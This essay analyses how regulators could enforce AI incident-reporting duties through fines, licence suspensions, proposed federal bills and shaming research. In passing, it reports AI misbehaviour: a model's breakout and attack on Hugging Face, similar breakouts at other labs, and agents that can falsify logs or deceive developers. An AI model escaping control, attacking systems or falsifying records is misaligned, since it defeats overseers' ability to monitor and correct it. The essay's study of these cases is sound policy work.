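But the experiment involved few centres and a tiny fine that didn't rise with repeated lateness, so it doesn't show that larger or rising fines have this effect. The mills in Shimshack and Ward's study also faced modest fines, yet their violations fell sharply. Perhaps managers saw each fine as a sign that more would follow. They may also have still thought that pollution was wrong. In the survey by Thornton and colleagues, 85% of respondents considered the punishment in their industry's case reasonable, and most of the others who gave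 an opinion thought it too lenient.

An authority can make a fine seem less like a price for not reporting by still requiring the missing report and by raising the fine for repeat offences. It should also explain what the company did wrong. Among managers who could describe a case in the survey, 97% remembered the offence and 83% the penalty, so knowledge of the offence may spread more widely than knowledge of the amount.

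### Slow cases and guarded reports

A company with good lawyers can delay a sanction for years. In the meantime, other developers know that the authority is willing to sue, but not whether it can win. Fewer than 4% of air-pollution fines are successfully contested, according to research cited by Blundell and colleagues. But a frontier developer can spend much more on its defence than a typical industrial plant can, and the AI laws contain many terms that no court has yet interpreted.

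An authority that loses its first case could have less credibility than if it had never sued, so it should begin with a breach it can prove easily. But the easiest breaches to prove often involve missing documents, and punishing those first might convince the industry that the law is only about paperwork. A good compromise would be a case against a developer that left out important information and still refused to supply it after receiving a clear notice. The authority would have to prove little more than the omission and the refusal.

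Punishment could also make companies less candid. The paper mills reported their own violations, so the number reported might have dropped after a fine because the mills had started lying. Shimshack and Ward compared months with and without an inspector on site, since mills that were hiding violations should have reported more of them when an inspector was present. There was no significant difference, even in the year after a fine. The test is imperfect, because only about 40% of inspections at such mills involved sampling.

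The mills also had strong reasons to be truthful. They had to report every month, inspectors came regularly, and employees who falsified figures could go to prison. AI developers report incidents only when they decide that one has occurred, and no inspector routinely checks, so the reassuring result from the mills may not apply to them. An authority that wants honest reports after a fine has to make developers clearly worse off for concealing an incident than for disclosing it. European privacy regulators have not always done this with the companies they oversee.

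### What Europe charges for a bad breach report

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives a company 72 hours to tell the authority about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company may send any missing details later. The maximum fine for breaking this duty is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty is therefore a close precedent for those in the AI laws, except that authorities have actually imposed fines for breaking it.

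Fines for reporting data breaches late have often been small. In 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a breach late and documenting it poorly. It had planned a smaller fine, but other European authorities objected. The Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting 22 days late that criminals had obtained the data of more than 4,000 customers.

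In December 2024 the Irish commission fined Meta €251 million over a breach in 2018 that had affected about 29 million Facebook accounts. Meta had reported the breach, but the commission found the report incomplete. It divided the total as follows:

| Meta's failure | Fine |
|---|---|
| Leaving required information out of the report | €8 million |
| Not documenting the breach properly | €3 million |
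| Not building data protection into the system's design | €130 million |
| Not limiting data processing by default to what was necessary | €110 million |

The two reporting failures accounted for €11 million, just over 4% of the total. The law sets the same maximum fine for all four failures, so it was the commission's choice to treat the design failures as more than 20 times as serious. This is understandable, since poor design exposed people's data, while a fuller report would only have helped the authority respond.

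Another company could still wrongly conclude from the split that it should conceal a breach. Suppose it expects a fine of €240 million for bad design if it reports the breach, and only €11 million more if it conceals the breach and the authority finds out. By the earlier formula, reporting is worthwhile only if the authority would discover and prove at least 96% of hidden breaches. Meta did not conceal its breach, and a company that did could expect a much larger fine than €11 million. But an authority that wants reports should state explicitly that concealment would bring a larger fine, and offer a discount for reporting like the one Kaplow and Shavell propose.

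The decision also came more than six years after the breach. If an AI authority took that long, the model involved would be several generations out of date, and many of the people who had hidden the incident might have left the company.

### When to move up a step

An authority should decide in advance what will make it escalate, and tell companies. Otherwise developers can't anticipate the next step, and a sanction may look like a reaction to bad publicity. The EPA's written criteria for high priority violators are a useful model. Blundell and colleagues report that the criteria included substantial breaches of monitoring, record-keeping or reporting rules, and any violation by a "chronic or recalcitrant violator".

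A company's failure to correct a breach after notice is the simplest ground for moving up a step. The authority doesn't have to know why the company missed the original deadline, because it has since explained the duty and allowed time to comply. Repeated warnings without a sanction can let a breach continue. In one case in the survey by Thornton and colleagues, a vice-president of a Denver electroplating company let metals flow into the city's sewers for years despite 56 warnings, and eventually received a 12-month sentence. An AI authority should send one formal notice with one deadline and then impose the sanction, unless the company raises a serious legal objection.

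A repeated breach suggests that the last response was too weak. The authority should count only missing or false reports as breaches, not the incidents themselves. A developer that promptly reports five incidents may have a safety problem, but it has obeyed the reporting duty five times. Escalating against it for those reports would reward rivals that report none. Old breaches should count for less after a few years without new ones.

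Concealment justifies skipping the warning. A warning lets a company correct a misunderstanding, but a company that deletes logs or lies to investigators is not acting on one. In another case in the survey, the manager of a Californian treatment plant went to prison for five months after letting wastewater bypass a disinfection chamber and tampering with the monitoring on 473 days. With AI, the authority would have to show that people at the company knew about the deception, because AI agents can falsify logs on their own.

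The seriousness of a violation should determine how quickly the authority acts and which step it starts on. The EPA considers a violation's potential harm as well as its actual harm. An AI authority should do the same, because a model that deceived its developer may have hurt nobody this time but could hurt someone later.

The four criteria could lead to steps like these:

| Situation | First response | If the company still does not comply |
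|---|---|---|
| Late routine document, no sign of intent | Reminder | Formal notice, then a daily penalty |
| Missing incident report, honest dispute about the definition | Formal notice with reasons and a deadline | Fine, with the legal question left to a court |
| Second missing report within a few years | Fine at a higher rate | Close supervision, with audits at the company's expense |
| Deliberate concealment | Large fine and close supervision | Court order and a further fine |
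| Concealment of a danger that continues | Immediate order to preserve records and contain the model | Restrictions on the company's permission to operate |

The European Commission could already take many of these steps, but California would need new legislation for most of them.

The criteria should also say how a company returns to normal treatment. The Texas refinery had to resolve every outstanding violation, including minor ones that would not have put it in the high-priority group. A regulator could require a developer to file all missing reports, repair its monitoring and pass a year of random checks on its alerts. Without those checks, a developer under close supervision could appear to have reformed simply by reporting nothing.

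## Suspending or withdrawing permission to operate

If a developer pays its fines and keeps concealing a dangerous model, the authority may have to stop the company from running it. A licence penalty suspends, restricts or withdraws permission to operate or to sell a product. It belongs at the top of the enforcement pyramid because it can do more damage than any fine, both to the company that broke the rule and to others.

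### Why stopping a business differs from fining it

A company can treat a fine as a business expense and keep operating, but a suspension stops the activity that would have earned the money to pay it. The company loses more revenue each day the suspension lasts. OpenAI takes in about $137 million a day, though a suspension would save it some running costs, such as computing power.

A suspension can therefore cost a developer more than any plausible fine. In the earlier example of a developer with a 2% chance of exposure, deterring concealment required a penalty of $980 million. OpenAI would lose roughly that much revenue during a one-week suspension.

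The suspension would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Businesses that had built products on the model would lose their service, perhaps overnight. The authority would have to answer their complaints, defend its order in an urgent court case and decide what the developer must do to regain permission.

These burdens make the threat hard to believe when the breach is small. Suppose an authority threatened to suspend OpenAI for a month because a quarterly risk summary was two weeks late. The suspension would cost the company about $4.1 billion in revenue, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of suspension would have an expected cost of $4.1 million. But OpenAI would have good reason to treat the chance as zero, since customers and politicians would protest immediately and a court would probably find the order disproportionate. When the authority then did nothing, other developers would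 take its next threat less seriously.

The threat is more believable when a developer has hidden an ongoing danger, because the authority would also be blamed if it left the model running and people died.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise did not disclose the dragging in its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year’s pedestrian crash*.

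California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial driverless service 22 days after the crash, with immediate effect and no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). CBS News reported that the legal grounds included unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information, so withholding information was itself a ground for suspension. The DMV said that Cruise had not initially supplied the full video of the crash. Cruise replied that it had shared the material swiftly and proactively, according to *Cruise Shuts Down Self Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*.

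The fines came much later. Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false record to influence the investigation (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop a charge if the company keeps to agreed terms. The agreement runs for three years (Claims Journal, 2024).

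| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of two permits, with no end date |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine |

The three fines add up to about $2.1 million, or about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had invested in Cruise's driverless taxi business. After the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless taxis across the United States, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

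The suspension did not cause all of this damage. Cruise chose to stop in other states, and General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding when it gave up. The DMV also considered the cars unsafe, so it might have suspended Cruise even if the company had described the dragging on the first day. The case is better evidence of how fast a licence penalty can work. Cruise already needed the DMV's permission to operate, so the department could withdraw it without first winning a lawsuit. Cruise had five days to appeal.

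NHTSA has since taken milder steps over late crash reports. In June 2025 it relaxed its reporting order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Two months later it opened an audit of Tesla, which had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Cruise's false report was deliberate, but Tesla's delay may have been a mistake, and an audit is a sensible way to find out.

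### Existing powers over general AI models

SB 53 requires no permit to train or release a model, so California has none to withdraw. The EU doesn't require one either, but under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists this among the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can also order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings.

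A provider that disobeys an Article 93 measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If a fifth of a company's sales came from Europe and all those sales depended on the model, about 55 days off the European market would lose it as much revenue as the maximum fine. A company that looked only at the money might then prefer to disobey and pay the fine, unless it expected the Commission to fine it again. A withdrawal also does little about a model whose weights anyone can download, since other people will already have copies.

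From January 2027, New York will bar large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The requirement resembles a licence, but the stated penalty is $1,000 a day, which OpenAI earns in less than a second. The duty still has some value because openly refusing to register would embarrass a large company, and a court could order the company to comply.

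The most forceful action so far came from the US Commerce Department. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Export controls let the government keep sensitive technology from foreign countries and people for national security or foreign policy reasons. They can also take a model away from domestic customers, because a company can't easily tell which of its users are foreign.

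The department was not enforcing a safety-reporting duty, because no federal law required Anthropic to report incidents and only the states can enforce their own acts. The action does show how powerful the tool is, since it kept two leading products off the market for 19 days, while California took 118 days just to sue OpenAI. But filing reports on time doesn't protect a developer from export controls, so the threat of export controls gives it no extra reason to file.

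The power to suspend or withdraw a model could discourage companies from reporting dangerous ones. A company that expects its report to end in a withdrawal will count the lost sales as a cost of reporting, as it would the damages from a lawsuit. An authority that can stop a model should therefore promise companies that report promptly a shorter or narrower order than it would impose on those it catches hiding something.

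### What the federal proposals would add

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give the federal government an explicit power to stop a model. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover development and internal use as well as sales, so it could have applied to the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in if the risk was grave enough.

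The procedure has two stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary can issue it on a preliminary assessment, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.
2. **Final order.** The Secretary must publish written reasons, with sensitive parts removed. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

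Every order must state what would end it. The order also covers modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on the model's output, so a company cannot escape it by quickly retraining the model and renaming it.

Breaking an order would bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, only about 7% of OpenAI's daily revenue, so the company could pay it and keep selling. The bill deals with this by requiring courts to order compliance. It also makes anyone who wilfully breaks an order liable to up to ten years in prison, which a company can't serve for its managers.

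The July text would also strengthen the reporting duty. Developers would have to report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. If a developer would report only when facing an $80 million fine, the maximum penalty would reach that amount after it had hidden an incident for 80 days. Large developers would need a disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model, and the penalty for not having one would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside assessor, who would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

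One clause would make these orders the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use export controls for that purpose, though it could presumably still use them for others, such as keeping a model from a hostile state.

Two newer proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public use, and the Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take effect after 18 months.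 In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors also promise civil penalties for violations.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to tell the Department of Homeland Security about an incident, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. However, it would probably not have covered that incident, because it excludes structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others.

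| Proposal | Power over models | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict | Introduced in July; one sponsor is revising it |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency orders; power to block internal or public use | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency orders to slow or shut down | In a House committee since July |

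None of these is law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. The revision of FRONTIER responds to a dispute over state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would have overridden state AI safety laws. Representative Lori Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

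Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. But President Trump has resisted binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member voted. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus yet on what a final law should contain.

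California could act sooner if its legislature gave the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The experts Governor Newsom convened recommended this in November, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### Steps short of a ban

Several milder restrictions could fill the gap between a fine and a ban.

A partial suspension stops only the dangerous activity. The California DMV let Cruise keep its permit to test cars with a safety driver, so the company could still work on its technology. The FRONTIER Act's orders could likewise apply to particular users, purposes or means of access. If a developer had hidden an AI agent's escape, an authority could bar it from running agents with internet access but let it keep offering its ordinary chatbot. Customers would lose much less than under a full suspension, so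 the developer would find the threat easier to believe.

A condition lets the company keep operating as long as it does something specific, such as giving an outside inspector access to its monitoring logs. FRONTIER would allow orders that apply only while a named safeguard is missing. The company could end the restriction by adding the safeguard, and the authority would not need to run the company.

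An authority can also order a suspension but delay its start. In December 2025 the California DMV decided to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars for 30 days over misleading marketing of its driver-assistance software, but gave the company time to correct the marketing first. Tesla stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV cancelled the suspension. Because the marketing was public, the DMV could easily check that Tesla had complied. An authority that delayed a suspension over a hidden incident would need access to logs to check compliance.

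Delaying a new model is probably the best of these steps when a report is missing. Existing customers keep the service they have, and the company can end the delay by filing. If a new model would earn a developer $10 million a day more than the old one, an eight-day delay would cost it $80 million. That is enough to make reporting worthwhile if reporting would cost the developer $20 million and it had a 20% chance of being caught not reporting. In a close race the delay could cost much more, because customers might move to a rival for good. The authority should therefore say in advance how long a delay could last and what would end it.

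Delaying a model's release doesn't stop the company from using it internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested slowing AI development in general by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use powerful new models to develop their successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An authority could adapt the idea by imposing a longer wait on a company that had concealed an incident, but it would need inspectors to check that the company was waiting.

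### Whether AI developers should need a licence

Suspending a company is simplest when it needed permission to operate in the first place, which is one argument for licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models before the politics of AI regulation shifted.

A licence makes the company bear the consequences of missing information. Under a reporting duty, a company that stays silent carries on as usual until someone finds out. If it needs approval to release a model, it has to wait until it has supplied the risk assessment, and the authority doesn't have to prove anything. This works for documents the authority knows to ask for, but a company could still leave a hidden incident out of its application. The authority could later suspend the licence over a false statement, much as the DMV suspended Cruise's permits partly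 for misrepresenting safety information.

Licensing also applies to a developer's competitors. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argues that voluntary safeguards fail because of the profit motive and a "collective action problem". A company that delays a model to test it properly may lose customers to one that doesn't. If every developer needs the same approval, caution puts each at less of a disadvantage, at least against rivals under the same law.

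But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a test before release binds companies only to the extent that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. An understaffed office would have to choose between delaying safe models and approving dangerous ones without testing them properly. The institute suggests that because there are only about five leading laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

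Opponents also fear losing useful technology and an advantage over other countries. Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This objection is weaker against brief checks on a few companies than against a long halt, but a backlog at the licensing office could turn brief checks into a long halt.

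Officials may also misuse the power. A government that can stop a company's main product can press it for favours unrelated to safety, and the company may give in before a court can hear the case. The danger is greater when the criteria are secret. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not disclose details of its voluntary scheme for examining models before release. FRONTIER's written findings, time limits and court review would make abuse harder. However, courts normally could not review a provisional order until the final order was issued, so a company could lose up to 45 days of sales first.

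Finally, a licence for public release would miss some of the most serious incidents. A model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and a company that kept its best models for its own use would never need a licence for them. To prevent such incidents, a licence would have to cover internal use, so officials would decide what a company may run on its own computers. That is much more intrusive than checking a product before it goes on sale, and hard to justify except for the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe.

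## How concern for status shapes the response

Enforcement can cost a company money and lower its status among peers, staff, customers and authorities. Two developers facing the same fine may therefore respond differently to the same warning. Managers at one may try to protect its reputation by filing the missing report, while managers at the other may try to do so by proving the authority wrong.

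Managers have three kinds of standing to worry about:

- **Standing with the public and customers.** A bank or hospital may avoid a developer that hid an incident.
- **Standing among peers and staff.** Engineers may leave a company they consider careless or dishonest, and researchers elsewhere may refuse to join it.
- **Standing with the authority.** Officials can treat a company as a respectable business that made a mistake or as a habitual offender, which affects how far they trust its next explanation.

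A private letter affects only a company's standing with the authority, unless someone leaks it. A public accusation also affects its standing with staff and investors, but if they think the rule is foolish, the chief executive may win their respect by fighting it.

### Resistant and dismissive defiance

Valerie Braithwaite (2009), in *Defiance in Taxation and Governance*, studied how Australians regarded their tax office after the government introduced a goods-and-services tax in 2000. She used national surveys from 2000, 2002 and 2005. She calls the stance a person takes towards an authority a motivational posture, and distinguishes five:

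- **Commitment:** going along with the authority willingly.
- **Capitulation:** going along because refusing is too much trouble.
- **Resistance:** objecting to how the authority uses its power, in the hope that it will change.
- **Disengagement:** ignoring the authority.
- **Game playing:** looking for ways around the rules.

Resistance is one kind of defiance. Disengagement and game playing together make up another, which she calls dismissive. A taxpayer who protests that a tax is unfair still accepts that the tax office has a job to do, while a dismissive taxpayer doesn't think the office should have any power over them.

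The two kinds of defiance respond to different things. People who thought the tax office acted with integrity were less resistant, but this belief made no difference to how dismissive they were. Dismissive people were more likely to evade tax, while resistant people were not. An AI authority could mistakenly concentrate on a developer that files every report but whose lawyers write angry letters, and overlook a polite developer that looks for ways around the reporting duty.

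Braithwaite attributes defiance partly to what she calls the status-seeking self, the side of a person that wants to do better than others in wealth, position, influence and achievement. She doesn't think this side is bad in itself, but it leads to dismissive defiance when people see no way to win under the authority's rules and someone else offers them a way to win by avoiding those rules. In taxation, aggressive advisers often made that offer.

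An AI developer might follow a law firm that interprets very narrowly when a company "discovers" an incident. A friendlier letter from the authority would probably not change that developer's behaviour. The authority would do better to settle what the word means, in guidance or in court, which would leave advisers less room to offer narrow interpretations.

Threats had mixed effects on these taxpayers. Braithwaite and Reinhart (2013), in *Deterrence, Coping Styles and Defiance*, found that people who saw a stronger deterrent evaded less tax. But those who felt more oppressed than morally obliged became resistant, and those who also tried to take control of what they paid became dismissive.

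This research relied on individuals' accounts of their own attitudes and conduct, so it is only suggestive about large companies. Within a frontier developer, for example, the safety team and the lawyers may take different postures. Tan and Braithwaite (2018), in *Motivations for Tax Compliance*, studied a closer case, small-business taxpayers in New Zealand, who cooperated in some circumstances and defied in others. They generally felt less distant from an authority they considered fair and trustworthy. Murphy (2016), in *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, used surveys of tax offenders and of people who had recently dealt with the police, and likewise found that fair treatment could promote compliance.

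### When punishment backfires

The criminologist Lawrence Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, set out to explain why punishment reduces crime in some cases, increases it in others and sometimes has no effect. He proposed that a sanction provokes defiance, meaning more or worse offending, when four conditions hold together:

1. The offender considers the sanction unfair.
2. The offender has weak bonds with the community that imposes it.
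3. The offender feels branded as a bad person.
4. The offender refuses to acknowledge any shame.

*Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending* (Bouffard and Piquero, 2010) was one of the first attempts to test all four conditions. It used interviews and police records for 212 men born in 1945 who had grown up in Philadelphia and had at least one police contact.

| How the man saw his first police contact | Men | Had further police contacts | Average total contacts |
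|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 109 | 52.3% | 3.3 |
| Unfair; strong bonds | 57 | 61.4% | 3.1 |
| Unfair or branding; weak bonds; accepted shame | 34 | 79.4% | 8.0 |
| Unfair or branding; weak bonds; denied shame | 12 | 66.7% | 7.1 |

Sherman's theory predicts the most offending in the last group, but the men who accepted their shame were more likely to offend again. Perceived unfairness and weak bonds together seem to matter more than denying shame. But only 12 men met all four conditions, and the measures were crude. Bouffard and Piquero judged a man's bonds by whether he had finished high school, and counted him as denying shame if he said he had feared nothing after the contact.

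A developer's bonds might be its customers in the jurisdiction, its government contracts and its hope of influencing the next law. If Sherman is right, a company with many such bonds will usually put up with a sanction it considers unfair, while one with few may fight it.

John Braithwaite, who co-developed the enforcement pyramid, distinguished two ways of shaming an offender in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989). Reintegrative shaming condemns the act but lets the offender return to good standing, while stigmatisation brands the offender as bad. In a later summary, Braithwaite (1993) wrote that shaming works best when it avoids stigmatisation.

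The best evidence for this comes from regulation. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, interviewed Australian nursing home inspectors about their attitudes, then compared how well the homes complied afterwards. Compliance improved significantly after visits from teams that favoured reintegrative shaming and worsened by about as much after visits from more stigmatising teams, with tolerant teams in between. Reintegrative shaming helped only where the home and the inspectors depended on each other.

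This study is more relevant to AI developers than the Philadelphia one because it concerns organisations and regulatory standards. However, it classified inspectors by what they believed, not by what they said to managers. It also does not support avoiding criticism altogether, since tolerant teams achieved less than teams that disapproved and then let the home recover its standing. If a developer hides an incident, officials should say plainly that this was wrong.

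John Braithwaite (2018) has since argued that defiance often outweighs deterrence. The American paper mills are evidence that this doesn't hold for every company, because violations fell about as much at the fined mills as at neighbouring mills.

### Publicity as a sanction

Many regulators already use publicity. *Shaming and Compliance* gives examples such as blacklists of tax offenders and public warnings about poorly performing schools and nursing homes. Regulators often justify these measures as transparency, but the publicity also warns customers and deters other offenders.

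In 2009 OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, began issuing a press release whenever a facility's safety violations led to a fine of at least $40,000. OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020).

Johnson (2020) used this rule in *Regulation by Shaming* to measure what the publicity achieved. A facility fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first fine was announced in a press release. If facilities near the first one and in the same industry then improve more than those near the second, publicity is the likely reason.

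Johnson found that these other facilities complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Publicity still depended on inspections, because OSHA had to inspect and fine a facility before it had anything to announce.

The evidence suggests that employers improved mainly to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Johnson told the American Economic Association that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect, but he added that workers at companies such as Google now publicise bad practices on social media. Frontier developers may be especially sensitive to their workers' reactions, since skilled researchers are hard to replace and can move to a rival. But the effect could also be weaker for these developers, because factory workers have their own safety at stake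 and news about a leading AI company spreads without a press release.

Publicity can also discourage reporting if the authority publicizes the wrong thing. Consider again the developer that would lose $20 million by reporting an incident and faces a maximum fine of $1 million for concealing it. Suppose bad publicity would cost it another $50 million.

- If the authority publicises only concealment, the total penalty for concealment is $51 million. The developer will report if it expects the authority to find and prove at least 28% of hidden incidents.
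- If the authority gives an honestly reported incident the same publicity, reporting costs $70 million. The developer will then report only if it expects the authority to find and prove nearly 99%.

An authority that wants reports should therefore publicise missing and false ones, and leave honest ones confidential unless the public needs a warning.

### Good standing before and after a finding

A company's existing status also affects how others judge it. In *Order in the Court*, McDonnell and King (2018) examined 556 employment discrimination cases that reached a jury between 1998 and 2008, all against large American companies. They measured each company's status by its score in *Fortune*'s survey of admired companies and adjusted for size, profits and other factors.

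| | Less admired company | More admired company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the jury finds it liable | Higher | About 10% lower |
| Predicted punitive damages if liable | $1.3 million | $3.1 million |

The two columns compare companies one standard deviation below and above average status. McDonnell and King attribute both results to jurors' expectations. While the facts are in doubt, jurors assume that an admired company behaved well. Once they decide that it discriminated, they feel betrayed and punish it more.

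McDonnell and King emphasise that admired companies are less likely to be found liable than less admired ones. But their figures imply that an admired company should expect to pay about twice as much in punitive damages per trial, because the increase in damages far outweighs the lower chance of losing. A separate reputation as a good employer also raised the damages, but did not make companies less likely to be found liable.

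An admired AI developer might similarly get the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear whether a model's deception was serious enough to report. It would then have good reason to dispute that it broke the law, and to settle before anyone ruled on the question. Officials and judges may react less strongly to a company's status than jurors do, though, and California's $1 million maximum penalty leaves little room to punish an admired company more harshly than others.

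### OpenAI's reply to California

OpenAI's complaint that California's lawsuit singled it out looks like resistant defiance, because the company objected to how the state was using its power without objecting to the state having it. In the same statement, quoted by CBS News, OpenAI promised to keep working with the Attorney General on safety standards for the whole industry. It also asked, in effect, to return to good standing by listing the corrections it had made since the Hugging Face attack. According to Scripps News, these included publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework to identify agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

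Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth before safety. This condemns the company as well as the act, so John Braithwaite's theory would predict some defiance. But the culture may be the cause. If it is, the state would have to say so to justify a court order that changes how the company works.

The complaint about unequal treatment has some basis. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. California has sued neither company. But Bonta had said he was examining Anthropic too, and enforcement often has to start with one company.

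Legal strategy explains OpenAI's reply just as well. Admitting fault would give the state evidence, and at least eight other states were already suing the company over harm ChatGPT had allegedly done to users. If OpenAI's managers mainly resent unequal treatment, they would probably cooperate more once California acts against a rival, whereas if they are following a legal strategy, their cooperation would probably depend more on the stage of the case and the terms of a possible settlement. Advocacy groups have also sued several AI companies together, so OpenAI cannot say that those groups singled it out. Comparing its replies to those groups with its reply to California would show whether it is just as combative without that grievance.

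### OpenAI's call for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, a month after announcing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed as a bill. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the act. By requesting a rule that would have covered its own failure, the company could show customers, staff and officials that it took the failure seriously.

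OpenAI also had less flattering reasons to ask. It was already rewriting its safety rules because of the attack, so a legal duty to monitor models in testing might have cost it little extra while imposing new costs on rivals. It wanted the amendment to cover only narrowly defined incidents, and may have hoped to avoid a broader one. As Engadget noted, OpenAI also hinted in its post that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard, and a company that helps write those laws may benefit for years.

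The best test of OpenAI's motives is whether it supports changes that would burden it, such as a duty to report every breakout, higher fines or state access to its logs. A company concerned only with appearances would probably lose interest in such changes when the news coverage fades. One seeking a competitive advantage would favour rules that burden its rivals more. Lobbying records and drafts sent to legislators could show whether OpenAI's private position matches its public one.

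### Meta and the EU code

More than 20 companies have signed the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026).

Meta broke no law by refusing to sign the code, which is voluntary. It may be resistant, if it accepts the Act but objects to the code, or dismissive, if it doesn't think the AI Office should supervise it at all. It may also have weighed the burden of signing, since a signatory has to send the AI Office detailed reports and make written commitments that officials can judge it against. Competition could encourage or discourage refusal, because a company that refuses saves this work but may lose customers who want a supplier with a recognised way of complying.

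Meta's next actions will be more informative than its refusal. If it fully answers information requests, reports serious incidents and documents another way of meeting the Act's requirements, the refusal was probably a disagreement about the code. Late, minimal answers and repeated challenges to the office's powers would suggest dismissive defiance. Meta's disclosure of a breakout in its own tests is some evidence against complete disengagement.

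xAI's choice is harder to explain by a general attitude to the AI Office. A company that rejected the office's authority would be unlikely to sign the chapter on safety, which demands the most contact with it. A separate calculation for each chapter fits better.

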